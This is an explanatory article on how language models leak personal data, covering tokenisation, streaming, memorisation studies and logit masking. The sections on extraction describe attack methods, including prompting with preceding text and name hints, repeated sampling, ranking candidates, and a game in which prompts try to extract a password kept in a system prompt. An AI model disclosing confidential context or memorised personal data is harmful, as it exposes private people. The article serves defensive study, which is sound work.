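# Leakage of personal data and harmful content from language models, and how generation-time controls address it

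## How a language model produces text and where a disclosure can be stopped

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that send e-mail or look up records all use language models. Some of the text these models write should never reach a reader, such as a stranger's phone number from the training data, a diagnosis copied from a patient file, or working instructions for a bomb. The firms that run these services try to detect and stop such text, and how much they can stop depends on when they check for it. Many services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a phone number can appear on the screen before any check has finished.

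A generation-time control acts before output text is released. After-release monitoring checks text that has already been released, either within seconds or later from stored records. The way a model produces an answer determines where each can intervene.

### The generation loop

Models read and write in tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a few digits, and a model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. An answer starts from the context, meaning everything the model receives when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any retrieved documents or tool results. From the context the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative or larger than 1, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

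$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates probability on fewer tokens. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives 0.3 as an example of a low temperature and 1 as a high one.

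Suppose the context ends with "You can reach Dr Varga on" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Candidate token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 4 | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| weekdays | 3 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
| the | 2 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| request | 1 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the start of a phone number. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that this tends to produce bland and repetitive text in open-ended writing. Most services therefore sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Some first trim the list, either with top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, or with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes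 a threshold p. With p = 0.85, only "555" and "weekdays" would remain in the example, with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Because the model samples its output, one harmless answer in a leak test is very weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will also be harmless. At a temperature of 1 and without trimming, the model begins the phone number in about 64 of 100 runs and writes something harmless in the other 36.

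The software then appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a new set of logits. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. The ordinary loop has no step for removing or changing a token once it is in the context, and every later token depends on it.

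### How a phone number breaks into tokens

The example treated "555" as one token, but whether it is one depends on the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenisers, with vocabularies from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. The tokenisers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.2 cut a run of digits into groups of three, so that "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while those of Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Google's Gemma-2 make each digit a separate token. The number 555-0142 therefore takes at least four tokens (555, the hyphen, 014 and 2) under the first rule and eight under the second.

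The final tokens can also differ from the grouping the rule suggests. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokeniser first cuts "username12345" into "username", "123" and "45", but its vocabulary has no token "123", so the final sequence is "username", "1", "23", "45". The tokeniser of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, cuts wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet, which breaks the e-mail address j.smith42@example.org into at least eight pieces.

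Spacing also affects how a number is tokenised. Under the rule of three, "555 01 42" and "555-0142" have different digit groups, though they are the same phone number. A control that works on tokens therefore has to cover every way a given tokeniser could encode the same identifier. Asking the model itself to mask identifiers presents a related difficulty. *SubTokenTest* (2026) includes a task in which a model must replace the middle four digits of an eleven-digit phone number with asterisks, and documents errors caused by tokenisation.

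Because an identifier spans several tokens, the model has to choose every one of them for the whole identifier to appear. The probability of a full sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, which *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) writes as

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid \mathbf{y}_{<i}, q)$$

where $q$ is the query, $L$ the number of tokens in the answer and $\mathbf{y}_{<i}$ the tokens before position $i$. If "555" has a probability of 0.644 and each of the next three tokens then has 0.95, the complete number appears with a probability of about 0.55.

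### Streaming

A service can wait for the loop to end and send the finished answer, or it can stream the answer, sending each piece as the model writes it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets developers choose. In an example from OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, the opening of a joke arrives as "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms", each in a separate message.

Services stream answers so that users can start reading sooner. In the campus tutoring system of *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), full answers often took around 6 to 10 seconds. Streaming does not shorten the computation, but students see the first words earlier. Usability research has long treated about one second as the limit for keeping a train of thought and about ten seconds as the point where attention drifts. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*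 (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) starts from these thresholds. *TokenFlow* (2025) scores a streaming service on the delay before the first token and on stalls, when the reader has caught up and has nothing left to read.

However, when Tan and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot, those who waited 2 seconds for the first token rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many participants took the delay as a sign of deliberation, although long waits occasionally frustrated people or made them doubt the chatbot's reliability. This suggests that a service may have more time for a check before the first word than its engineers assume. The experiment did not test pauses in the middle of an answer, because the text appeared at a constant speed once it had begun.

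That constant speed was 25 tokens per second, or one every 40 milliseconds, so a four-token phone number is complete in about a sixth of a second.

### Personal data and harmful content

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, either alone or combined with other facts linked to that person, according to the glossary entry *personal data* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another NIST entry gives names, social security numbers, dates of birth and biometric records as examples, along with medical, financial and employment information linkable to an individual.

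Detection software often has a narrower target. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) looks for twelve kinds of structured identifier, including phone numbers, e-mail addresses, passport numbers, patient numbers and bank account numbers. Some of these are easy to recognise, such as e-mail addresses, which can usually be identified by their format alone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data more broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (RGPD, *Article 4 Definitions*). Identification can be indirect, for instance through location data or details of someone's health, finances or social position. The sentence "the only dentist in the village is in treatment for alcoholism" contains no name or number, so a detector for the twelve structured identifiers would find nothing.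 Yet if the conversation has made clear which village, every neighbour knows who the dentist is. The definition looks likely to last. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep it as they entered negotiations over a package of amendments to EU digital law.

Harmful content is text that a provider's policy or the law forbids a system to produce. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibits help with explosives and biological weapons, incitement to violent extremism, and methods of suicide or self-harm, among other things. Legislators have begun to regulate output directly. California's law on companion chatbots (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) bars operators from letting these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content.

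Neither personal data nor harmful content can be defined by a fixed list of words. A restaurant's phone number is a useful answer, while a private person's may be a violation, even though the two numbers look alike. Anthropic runs programmes through which security and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards, so the same paragraph can be acceptable for one customer and blocked for another. The output alone therefore doesn't contain all the information needed to decide whether to block it.

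### Where a provider can step in

Controls can act at five points in the generation loop and the delivery of its output, listed here in the order an answer passes through them.

| Place | What exists at that moment | What a control can do there |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The request, documents and tool results, with no new text yet | Remove a record before the model reads it, or refuse the request |
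| The next-token probabilities | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Rule out a token or make it less likely |
| The chosen token, before sending | Text that only the provider's systems hold | Delay, replace or delete it |
| The text just after sending | Text on a screen or in another program | Stop the rest of the answer, or take back what is on display |
| Stored records | Complete conversations | Find incidents, warn the people affected, suspend accounts, repair the system |

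Controls at the first three places are generation-time controls. For example, a filter can set the probability of a forbidden token to zero so that the draw cannot select it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to keep a model from writing invalid program code. A service can also hold chosen tokens in a buffer and send them only after a check has finished. Deleting a token from the buffer keeps it from the reader, but it still influences what the model writes next unless the software also removes it from the context.

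Commercial products divide the route somewhat differently. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which customers can scan for risks, including PII: the user's input, the call an agent makes to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The user's input and the tool's response are both part of the context. A tool call is output, though it goes to a program.

Release, the moment output text reaches a reader, another program or another model, falls between the third and fourth places in the table. A service that sends finished answers releases each one once. A streaming service releases text dozens or hundreds of times per answer, and any check meant to come before release has to finish before each of those moments. OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes moderation harder because partial text may be harder to evaluate. Developers can also request moderation scores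 along with an answer, but those scores arrive only when the full output is available, after a reader of the stream has seen nearly all of it.

Release matters because it can rarely be undone. A reader who has seen a phone number can remember it, write it down or take a screenshot before the screen is cleared. Release to a program can be worse, because the program can act immediately. OpenAI's interface also streams the arguments of tool calls, which are the details a model supplies to make another program do something. If an agent's mail tool sends a message as soon as those arguments are complete, a patient's diagnosis may reach an outside mailbox before a check on the agent's final answer begins. Whether anything scans the call depends on the settings. In an example from Microsoft, an agent has a control for violent content on the user's input and the final output but not on tool calls,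 so its tool calls are not scanned for violence.

### Recall and false positives

Many of these controls rely on a detector, which can miss a real violation or flag acceptable text, an error called a false positive. Recall is the share of real violations that the detector catches.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain someone's private phone number. The detector flags 18 of those 20, a recall of 90%, along with 10 of the 980 harmless answers. Those 10 false positives are only about 1% of the harmless answers, but they make up more than a third of the 28 alarms. If private numbers were ten times rarer and the detector were unchanged, there would be about 10 false alarms for every 2 correct ones. When violations are that rare, even a good detector mostly interrupts people who have done nothing wrong.

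For example, an earlier set of search patterns mistook parts of longer numbers for phone numbers. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) improves on it with a detector that rejects a match if another digit follows it, checks that the area code follows the North American numbering plan, and looks in the surrounding text for signs of a part number or an ISBN. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* instead flags any identifier that the context supports, without checking whether its format is valid, and leaves each application to decide which ones matter. This catches partly masked numbers but also produces more alarms for someone to sort through.

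Checking text while the model is still writing it adds a timing problem. The rule about a following digit depends on the next character, which the model has not yet produced when the detector reaches the tenth digit. The detector can wait for one more token or decide without it.

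## How a few tokens can reveal personal data

The origin of a leaked phone number determines which control could have stopped it, but the number looks the same whatever its origin. The model may have memorised the number in training, copied it from confidential material in the context, or inferred it from other facts. It may also have falsely associated a real person's number with someone else.

### Four origins of personal data in an answer

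Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific passages of its training data. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) count a passage as memorised if some prompt can make the model generate a very close copy. They explain that the model does not contain literal copies of its training documents. Removing records from the context does not stop a model from leaking memorised passages, because they come from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

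Personal data can also leak more directly, from confidential text in the model's context. A support assistant may be given a customer's file with an instruction not to disclose it, and still copy a line into its answer. The line may also appear in the reasoning text that some models write before answering, or in a message to another agent, and a secret can influence outputs that never mention it. The provider's software can compare the output with the exact text that must not appear, which it usually can't do for memorised data because the provider has no list of that data.

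Language models can disclose personal facts that nobody stated, by inferring them. Suppose a user has mentioned three appointments a week at a dialysis clinic and asks an assistant to draft a message explaining some absences to colleagues. If the draft mentions kidney failure, it discloses a diagnosis the user never mentioned. Models can also infer who someone is. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models picked up identity signals from large collections of text and used them to unmask anonymous authors.

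In a false association, the model gives a real phone number but attributes it to the wrong person or business. For example, a user asks for a pharmacy's number and gets a stranger's mobile number. This is hard for a detector to catch because it would need information about whose number it is.

### The phone-number cases of 2026

Eileen Guo's article "AI chatbots are giving out people's real phone numbers" (MIT Technology Review, 13 May 2026) describes people who were flooded with misdirected calls, according to Gizmodo (2026). One of them, a software developer in Israel, began to get customer-service calls after Google's chatbot Gemini gave out his number. The article also covers ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026).

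The developer's case is evidence of false association, since the callers wanted a company and reached him. It does not show how Gemini got his number. Gizmodo describes a general assumption that such numbers come from training data, but this is only an assumption. A chatbot that searches the web can also copy a number from a retrieved page in its context, even if the model never memorised it.

Gizmodo's reporter then tried several chatbots, and ChatGPT gave out the reporter's own address and phone number. This is a different kind of disclosure because ChatGPT attributed the details to the right person. Either memorisation or web search could explain it.

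In November, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, reported that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given them his number by mistake. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, calls such errors hallucinations, the usual word for false statements a model makes up.

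The label fits the claim that Fernando's phone belonged to a pharmacy, but it explains the digits less well. Two chatbots from different companies are very unlikely to invent the same nine-digit number independently. A shared source, such as a web page that lists the number wrongly, seems more likely to me.

The source was still under investigation when Radar Digital covered the case in *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), which names Gemini Flash as the Google model involved.

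To find out whether the model learned the number in training or retrieved it from the web, an investigator would have to repeat the customers' questions many times with web search switched off, because a single answer without the number proves little. If the number still appeared, the model would have learned it in training. If it appeared only with search on, the retrieved pages should contain it. Completing the test would also require checking the logs and training data, which only the providers can do.

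Some wrong phone numbers also reach chatbots because someone profits from them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes chatbots and search engines that sent consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. In these cases the number belongs to a fraudster, which puts the caller at risk.

### When one token is enough

Suppose someone asks an assistant with access to patient records, "Does Anna Kovács have epilepsy?" The single-token answer "Yes" discloses her diagnosis. A detector that checks only the output finds no name or medical term, because both are in the question.

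How much the reader learns depends on what they already believed. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the reader thought Anna had a 1 in 100 chance of having epilepsy, a reliable "yes" carries $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. If the reader thought the chance was 1 in 2, "yes" carries only one bit. But that one bit may do more harm, because a reader who already suspected epilepsy may be an employer looking for confirmation.

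A phone number usually takes several tokens. Each digit of a ten-digit number cuts the number of candidates by a factor of ten, so it provides $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits of information. The table shows what remains after each token, assuming the tokeniser groups digits in threes and every combination is equally likely.

| Digits on the screen | Numbers still possible | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
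| 0 | 10,000,000,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 33.2 |

A control that stops the model just before the last digit of a phone number leaves only ten possible numbers, and a persistent caller can try them all in a few minutes. Hiding the last digit of a payment card number gives no protection, because it is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the others.

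A reader who already knows something about the number can identify it from far fewer tokens. If they know that it belongs to one of 200 phones in an office, all with the same first six digits, they learn nothing from the first two tokens but can usually identify the phone from the third. A reader choosing between two numbers that differ in their first digit needs only the first token. The provider rarely knows what a reader already knows, so no fixed number of digits is safe to show.

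Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much a small hint helps a model complete people's names. They fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on German hospital discharge summaries. They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a patient's or doctor's name. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters completed one name correctly. When the researchers added the first letter of each name, it completed 91, although these were only 15 different names. The original model, which had not seen the summaries, went from 1 to 25 with the same hint, so part of the gain came from guessing.

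A single token can also determine whether a model reproduces a long memorised passage. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a model received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and had to continue it. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding took another and the text drifted away from the original. If the 37th token had been correct, every remaining token of the passage would have been the most probable one. Sampling sometimes picks the correct 37th token, and it reproduced the full 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2%.

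### The probability of extraction

That 16.2% is a product of token probabilities, like the probability of the four-token phone number in the previous section. Products of many probabilities become very small, so Furukawa and Oprea add the logarithms instead.

Suppose a tokeniser makes each digit a separate token, and the model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a probability of just over one half when it reaches that digit. Sampling would then produce the whole number about once in a thousand attempts. A random guess would succeed once in ten billion, so the model has clearly learned something about this number. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, because the correct digit is the most likely one at every step.

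One in a thousand is still a lot for a service that answers the same question many times. If $p$ is the probability that one answer contains a given string, the probability that it is absent is $1-p$. For $n$ independent answers, the chance of at least one appearance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. On average, the number appears once in a thousand answers, but about 37% of batches that size do not contain it and some contain it twice or more.

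Hayes and colleagues built a measure of memorisation on this formula. They call a passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts reproduce it at least once with a probability of at least $p$. Their $p$ is the target for the whole series of attempts, so it needs a different letter here. Writing $P$ for the target and keeping $p$ for a single answer, the number of attempts is

$$n\geq\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

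If a string has a $p = 0.001$ chance of appearing in each answer, it takes 693 answers to have an even chance of seeing it at least once and 2,995 to have a 95% chance. One pass of the known passage through the model gives the token probabilities needed for this estimate, so nobody has to generate all those answers. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to models that don't have to write from left to right. It multiplies the probabilities at the steps where the model recovers each token.

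For their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company. The e-mails were part of the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of an example and tested whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. They compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 1.

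| Model | Extracted with greedy decoding | Maximum with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 3.07% | 16.07% |

A single greedy test therefore missed most of what repeated sampling could eventually extract, and the gap was larger for the larger model. Top-k sampling limits how much can be extracted because it only selects from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. No number of attempts will produce a passage that needs a token outside that set.

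For a user who asks only a few times, the greedy test can exaggerate the risk. When Hayes and colleagues required a 50% chance of extraction, the smaller model needed more than 17 attempts per passage to approach its greedy rate. When they required a 99.9% chance, it needed more than 169. They suggest that providers limit the number of queries per user. This helps against one persistent attacker, but it doesn't prevent a leak to one of a million users who each ask once.

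With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 e-mails from a spam collection that the model had not seen in training. Even with a required probability of only 10%, the rate stayed at effectively zero until they allowed more than 50,000 attempts. Nearly all the Enron matches therefore reflect memorisation. Most of the experiments did not separate personal data from other text. However, one used phone numbers repeated in the training data, and the model was more likely to reproduce those that appeared more often.

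### A password that can leak at the first token

The formula with a single $p$ describes one prompt repeated many times. Real users write different prompts, and a rare one may be far more dangerous than the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million requests. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while a service that handles ten billion requests would receive about a hundred.

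They studied such rare failures with a password game, a simple case of confidential context. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. They then used other prompts to try to extract it. Each password was a single token, so the model could reveal it in the first token of its reply.

In a stricter version of the game, the model's instructions were to answer every extraction attempt with "ACCESS DENIED". Schwarzer and Niekum tested Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on seven passwords kept out of training. For each password, they used the 32 riskiest prompts and 64 random ones, and sampled four answers of up to 64 tokens per prompt. Three repetitions of the experiment produced 8,064 answers in total.

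Before the additional training, the model leaked the password in 388 answers, or 4.8% of them. The password was the first token in 218 of these answers and appeared later in the other 170, so a check limited to the first token would have missed 44% of the leaks. A third of the prompts were the most dangerous available, so the 4.8% is not an everyday leak rate.

The researchers then compared two kinds of training. One directly lowered the probability that the reply would begin with the password. The other, forecastability training, was meant to make the worst leaks predictable from a small test. It scored each prompt by how likely the password was as the first token, fitted a straight line to the highest scores in a small set of prompts, and extended the line to predict the highest scores in a larger set. It then adjusted the model to reduce the prediction error.

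A model can become more predictable by leaking more. In an earlier run on a smaller model, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore used only adjustments that would lower a prompt's own risk score, and it penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

After either kind of training, Qwen3-4B leaked the password in none of 8,064 answers. Both methods scored only the first token, so the model could have learned to delay the password instead of withholding it, but the test found no sign of that. If the answers were independent, zero leaks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,700 at the 95% confidence level, but many answers shared a prompt, so they were not fully independent. The search for the password itself could also have missed a translation or an encoded version.

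### How much personal data models memorise

Researchers need a model's training data to measure how much personal data it has memorised, because otherwise they can't tell a memorised phone number from an invented one. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) therefore used older open models with a public training corpus in *Private Memorization Editing*. The largest was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. They collected 3,333 e-mail addresses and 4,503 phone numbers from the corpus and prompted each model with the text that preceded each one.

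| Preceding text given to GPT-J | Correct e-mail addresses | Correct phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 99 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 125 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 161 |

With 200 tokens of preceding text, GPT-J wrote 3,240 phone numbers, of which only 161 (5%) were correct. Some of the other 3,079 may well belong to real people, so a model could link a person to someone else's number even if no web page contains that error. The models were much worse at answering questions that gave only a person's name, and the most successful attack of this kind recovered 68 e-mail addresses. This suggests that GPT-J had mostly learned what text follows a given passage, and had much less often learned which person an address belongs to.

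Prompt length also affects whether a repair appears to work. Ruzzetti and colleagues tried several ways to remove memorised data from the models. After repair with one existing method, GRACE, GPT-J no longer produced any of the 161 phone numbers when given the 200-token prompts used for the repair. When given only 100 tokens of the same text, it still produced 121 of the 125 numbers it had produced at that length before the repair.

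Many companies fine-tune a model on their own records, and measurements conflict on how much personal data these models reveal. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and legal conversations with invented personal details. They then ranked the model's most likely completions for each person, given only the person's name. In the medical data, the correct e-mail address was among the top 50 candidates in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. The model could infer some addresses even before fine-tuning because people often build them from their names. The rate for city of residence rose from 11.1% to 15.7%, while the rate for date of birth stayed near zero, at 0.2%.

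An attacker who also had the rest of the medical record, with the personal details removed, found the city in 22.6% of cases. The problem also affects closed models. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its programming interface and then found the correct e-mail address among the top 50 candidates in 13.2% of attempts, up from 5.5%. These figures are for an attacker who can see token probabilities and rank candidates. Someone who reads a single sampled answer would see far fewer correct addresses.

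Fine-tuning does not always increase leakage. In the same study, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with three billion parameters, became 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce the right e-mail address among its top five candidates, while the 14-billion-parameter model became 13.8 points more likely to do so. Szep and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in their hospital models when they separately counted how often a model completed a name correctly and how often it produced any name from the hospital's records.

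| Model | Correct name, before and after fine-tuning | Any name in the records, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 1,781 → 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 1,183 → 1,437 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 1,234 → 499 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 3,272 → 9,185 |

Fine-tuning lowered leakage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B under the stricter count, but raised it in both under the broader count. Both counts include matches that don't come from memorisation. The hospital's records were private, so the matches before fine-tuning must come largely from common names and clues in the prompt. The broader count also includes repetitions. Llama 3.1 8B produced three times as many matches after fine-tuning, but the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310.

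The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the type of data. Fine-tuning on the hospital records sometimes made dates and postal codes harder to extract, while fine-tuning on a synthetic financial dataset made every type of personal data easier to extract.

One likely reason the two studies disagree is that the personal data appeared in different parts of the training examples. Furukawa and Oprea placed it in the replies the model learned to write, so training rewarded the model for reproducing it. In the hospital study, names appeared only in the input, and the model's task was to write something else, such as a follow-up plan. Repetition also mattered less in the hospital data than in the phone-number experiment by Hayes and colleagues. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent,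 yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) about tenfold.

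## Blocking personal data before it is sampled

Logit masking sets a token's probability to zero before sampling. If a mask covers every token that could complete a phone number, the model cannot produce that number, however well it has memorised it. The method requires no retraining and works whether the number came from training data or from a document in the context. However, the software has to recognise the number before it has been fully generated.

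### How a mask works

Before each draw, the software takes the text so far and tests every token in the vocabulary to see whether adding it would break a rule. Maninger and colleagues call the component that does this a completion engine. It returns a mask with a value $m_i$ for each token, 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The software sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax function turns into a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to 1 again:

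$$p'_i=\frac{m_i\,p_i}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j m_j\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, and $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking. The model samples from the new probabilities, and the software repeats the check for the next token.

In the earlier example, the model gave "555" a probability of 0.644 as the next token after "You can reach Dr Varga on". Masking that token leaves $Z = 0.356$. The probability of "weekdays" then rises from 0.237 to 0.67, "the" rises to 0.24 and "request" to 0.09.

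Order matters when a service both masks tokens and trims the list of candidates, because a service that kept only the most probable token and then masked it would have nothing left to sample. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, therefore apply the mask before trimming.

Testing every token in the vocabulary at each step takes a lot of computation. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens, so at 25 tokens per second this would take about 6.6 million tests per second for a single answer. A faster method is to draw a token first and test only that one. If it breaks a rule, the software removes it from the candidates and draws again, which gives the same probabilities as masking every forbidden token in advance.

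Masking can make the model write something wrong. Suppose the model has written the first nine digits of a private phone number and gives the correct last digit a probability of 0.95, another digit 0.03 and a full stop 0.02. If the rule forbids only this number, masking the correct digit raises the probability of the wrong digit to 0.6. The answer then probably contains a complete phone number that belongs to someone else. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes the general problem that masking can push a model towards text that satisfies the rule but is wrong when the model gives little probability to the allowed continuations.

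### Patterns, lists and training text

A rule can describe what personal data looks like, list the exact strings to block, or forbid passages from the training data.

The usual way to describe a format is a regular expression, a short formula such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applies such patterns to e-mail addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers. The software checks a rolling window of recent text for the beginnings of these patterns and masks tokens that would extend them. The paper reports substantially less leakage on a synthetic test with 14 kinds of PII, including prompts that supply the true beginning of a record. A pattern needs no list of people, so it can also block numbers that the provider has never seen, but it blocks matching numbers regardless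 of whose they are.

Software often checks text against a regular expression with an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each character. Eleven states are enough to detect a ten-digit number, one for each count of digits seen so far, from zero to ten. Forbidding many patterns at once is harder, because a single automaton may need a separate state for every combination of partial matches. Ten patterns with eleven states each could require as many as $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, states. NCO, a 2026 decoding method, avoids building an automaton that large. Tracking the ten patterns separately, for example, would take only 110 states.

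A list contains the exact strings to block, such as the names of patients on a ward. It can cover information with no recognisable format, but someone has to compile it, and the list is itself sensitive. The mask also has to allow beginnings that blocked strings share with ordinary text. A hospital cannot block "Anna" to protect Anna Kovács, so its mask acts only when the surname is nearly complete, and the reader may already have seen "Anna Kov".

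Lists of banned words are harder to write for inflected languages. In Czech, "Anna" becomes "Anny", "Anně", "Annu" or "Annou" depending on its role in the sentence. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Varis and colleagues banned words from English-to-Czech translations and studied how the banned expressions survived in changed form, most interestingly as other forms of the same word.

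The third kind of rule compares the output with the training data. Ippolito and colleagues built such a system, MemFree, in 2022. At each step it checks whether the next token would complete a run of $n$ tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, it masks that token.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text before every token would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can wrongly report that it contains a run of tokens but never misses one that was added. The filter for an 800-gigabyte training set took up 1.6 gigabytes without runs that occurred only once. Including them would have increased it to 40.5 gigabytes.

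For their main experiments, Ippolito and colleagues chose $n = 10$ and entered into the filter only runs that occurred at least ten times. These settings suit licences and famous speeches, which appear on many web pages, better than personal data. A private phone number may appear only once in the training data. If the number is only four tokens long, any ten-token run containing it also includes six tokens of surrounding text, so the filter finds no match when the model puts the number in a new sentence. Setting $n = 4$ would catch the number but also block many ordinary phrases.

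### When the mask should act

If a model writes one digit per token and is about to produce the private number 555-014-2739, a pattern that matches only complete ten-digit numbers won't block any of the first nine digits. At the tenth, the software masks every digit token because any of them would complete a match, and the answer breaks off after 555-014-273. If the answer is streamed, the reader has already received those nine digits.

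Masking earlier hides more of the number but also blocks more harmless text. The table shows the effect of different limits, with hyphens counted as part of the number.

| First digit the mask blocks | Digits already visible | Numbers still possible | Harmless text it also blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 9 | 10 | Public helplines, ten-digit order numbers |
| Seventh | 6 | 10,000 | Eight-digit order numbers as well |
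| Fourth | 3 | 10,000,000 | Years and most postal codes as well |
| First | 0 | 10,000,000,000 | Every number written in digits |

Suppose an online shop's assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 contain an eight-digit order number, 100 contain a public ten-digit helpline number, and 5 contain a customer's private ten-digit number. A mask on the tenth digit interrupts 105 answers, 100 of which were correct and useful, and still reveals nine digits of each private number. A mask on the seventh digit interrupts 705 answers, 700 of them harmless, and still reveals six digits of each private number, which leaves only 10,000 candidates. No choice of digit can block the private numbers without also blocking the helplines, because both have the same format.

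The shop could instead list the allowed numbers. Once the model begins a phone number, the mask would permit only digits that continue one of the shop's helpline numbers. This also prevents the false associations described earlier.

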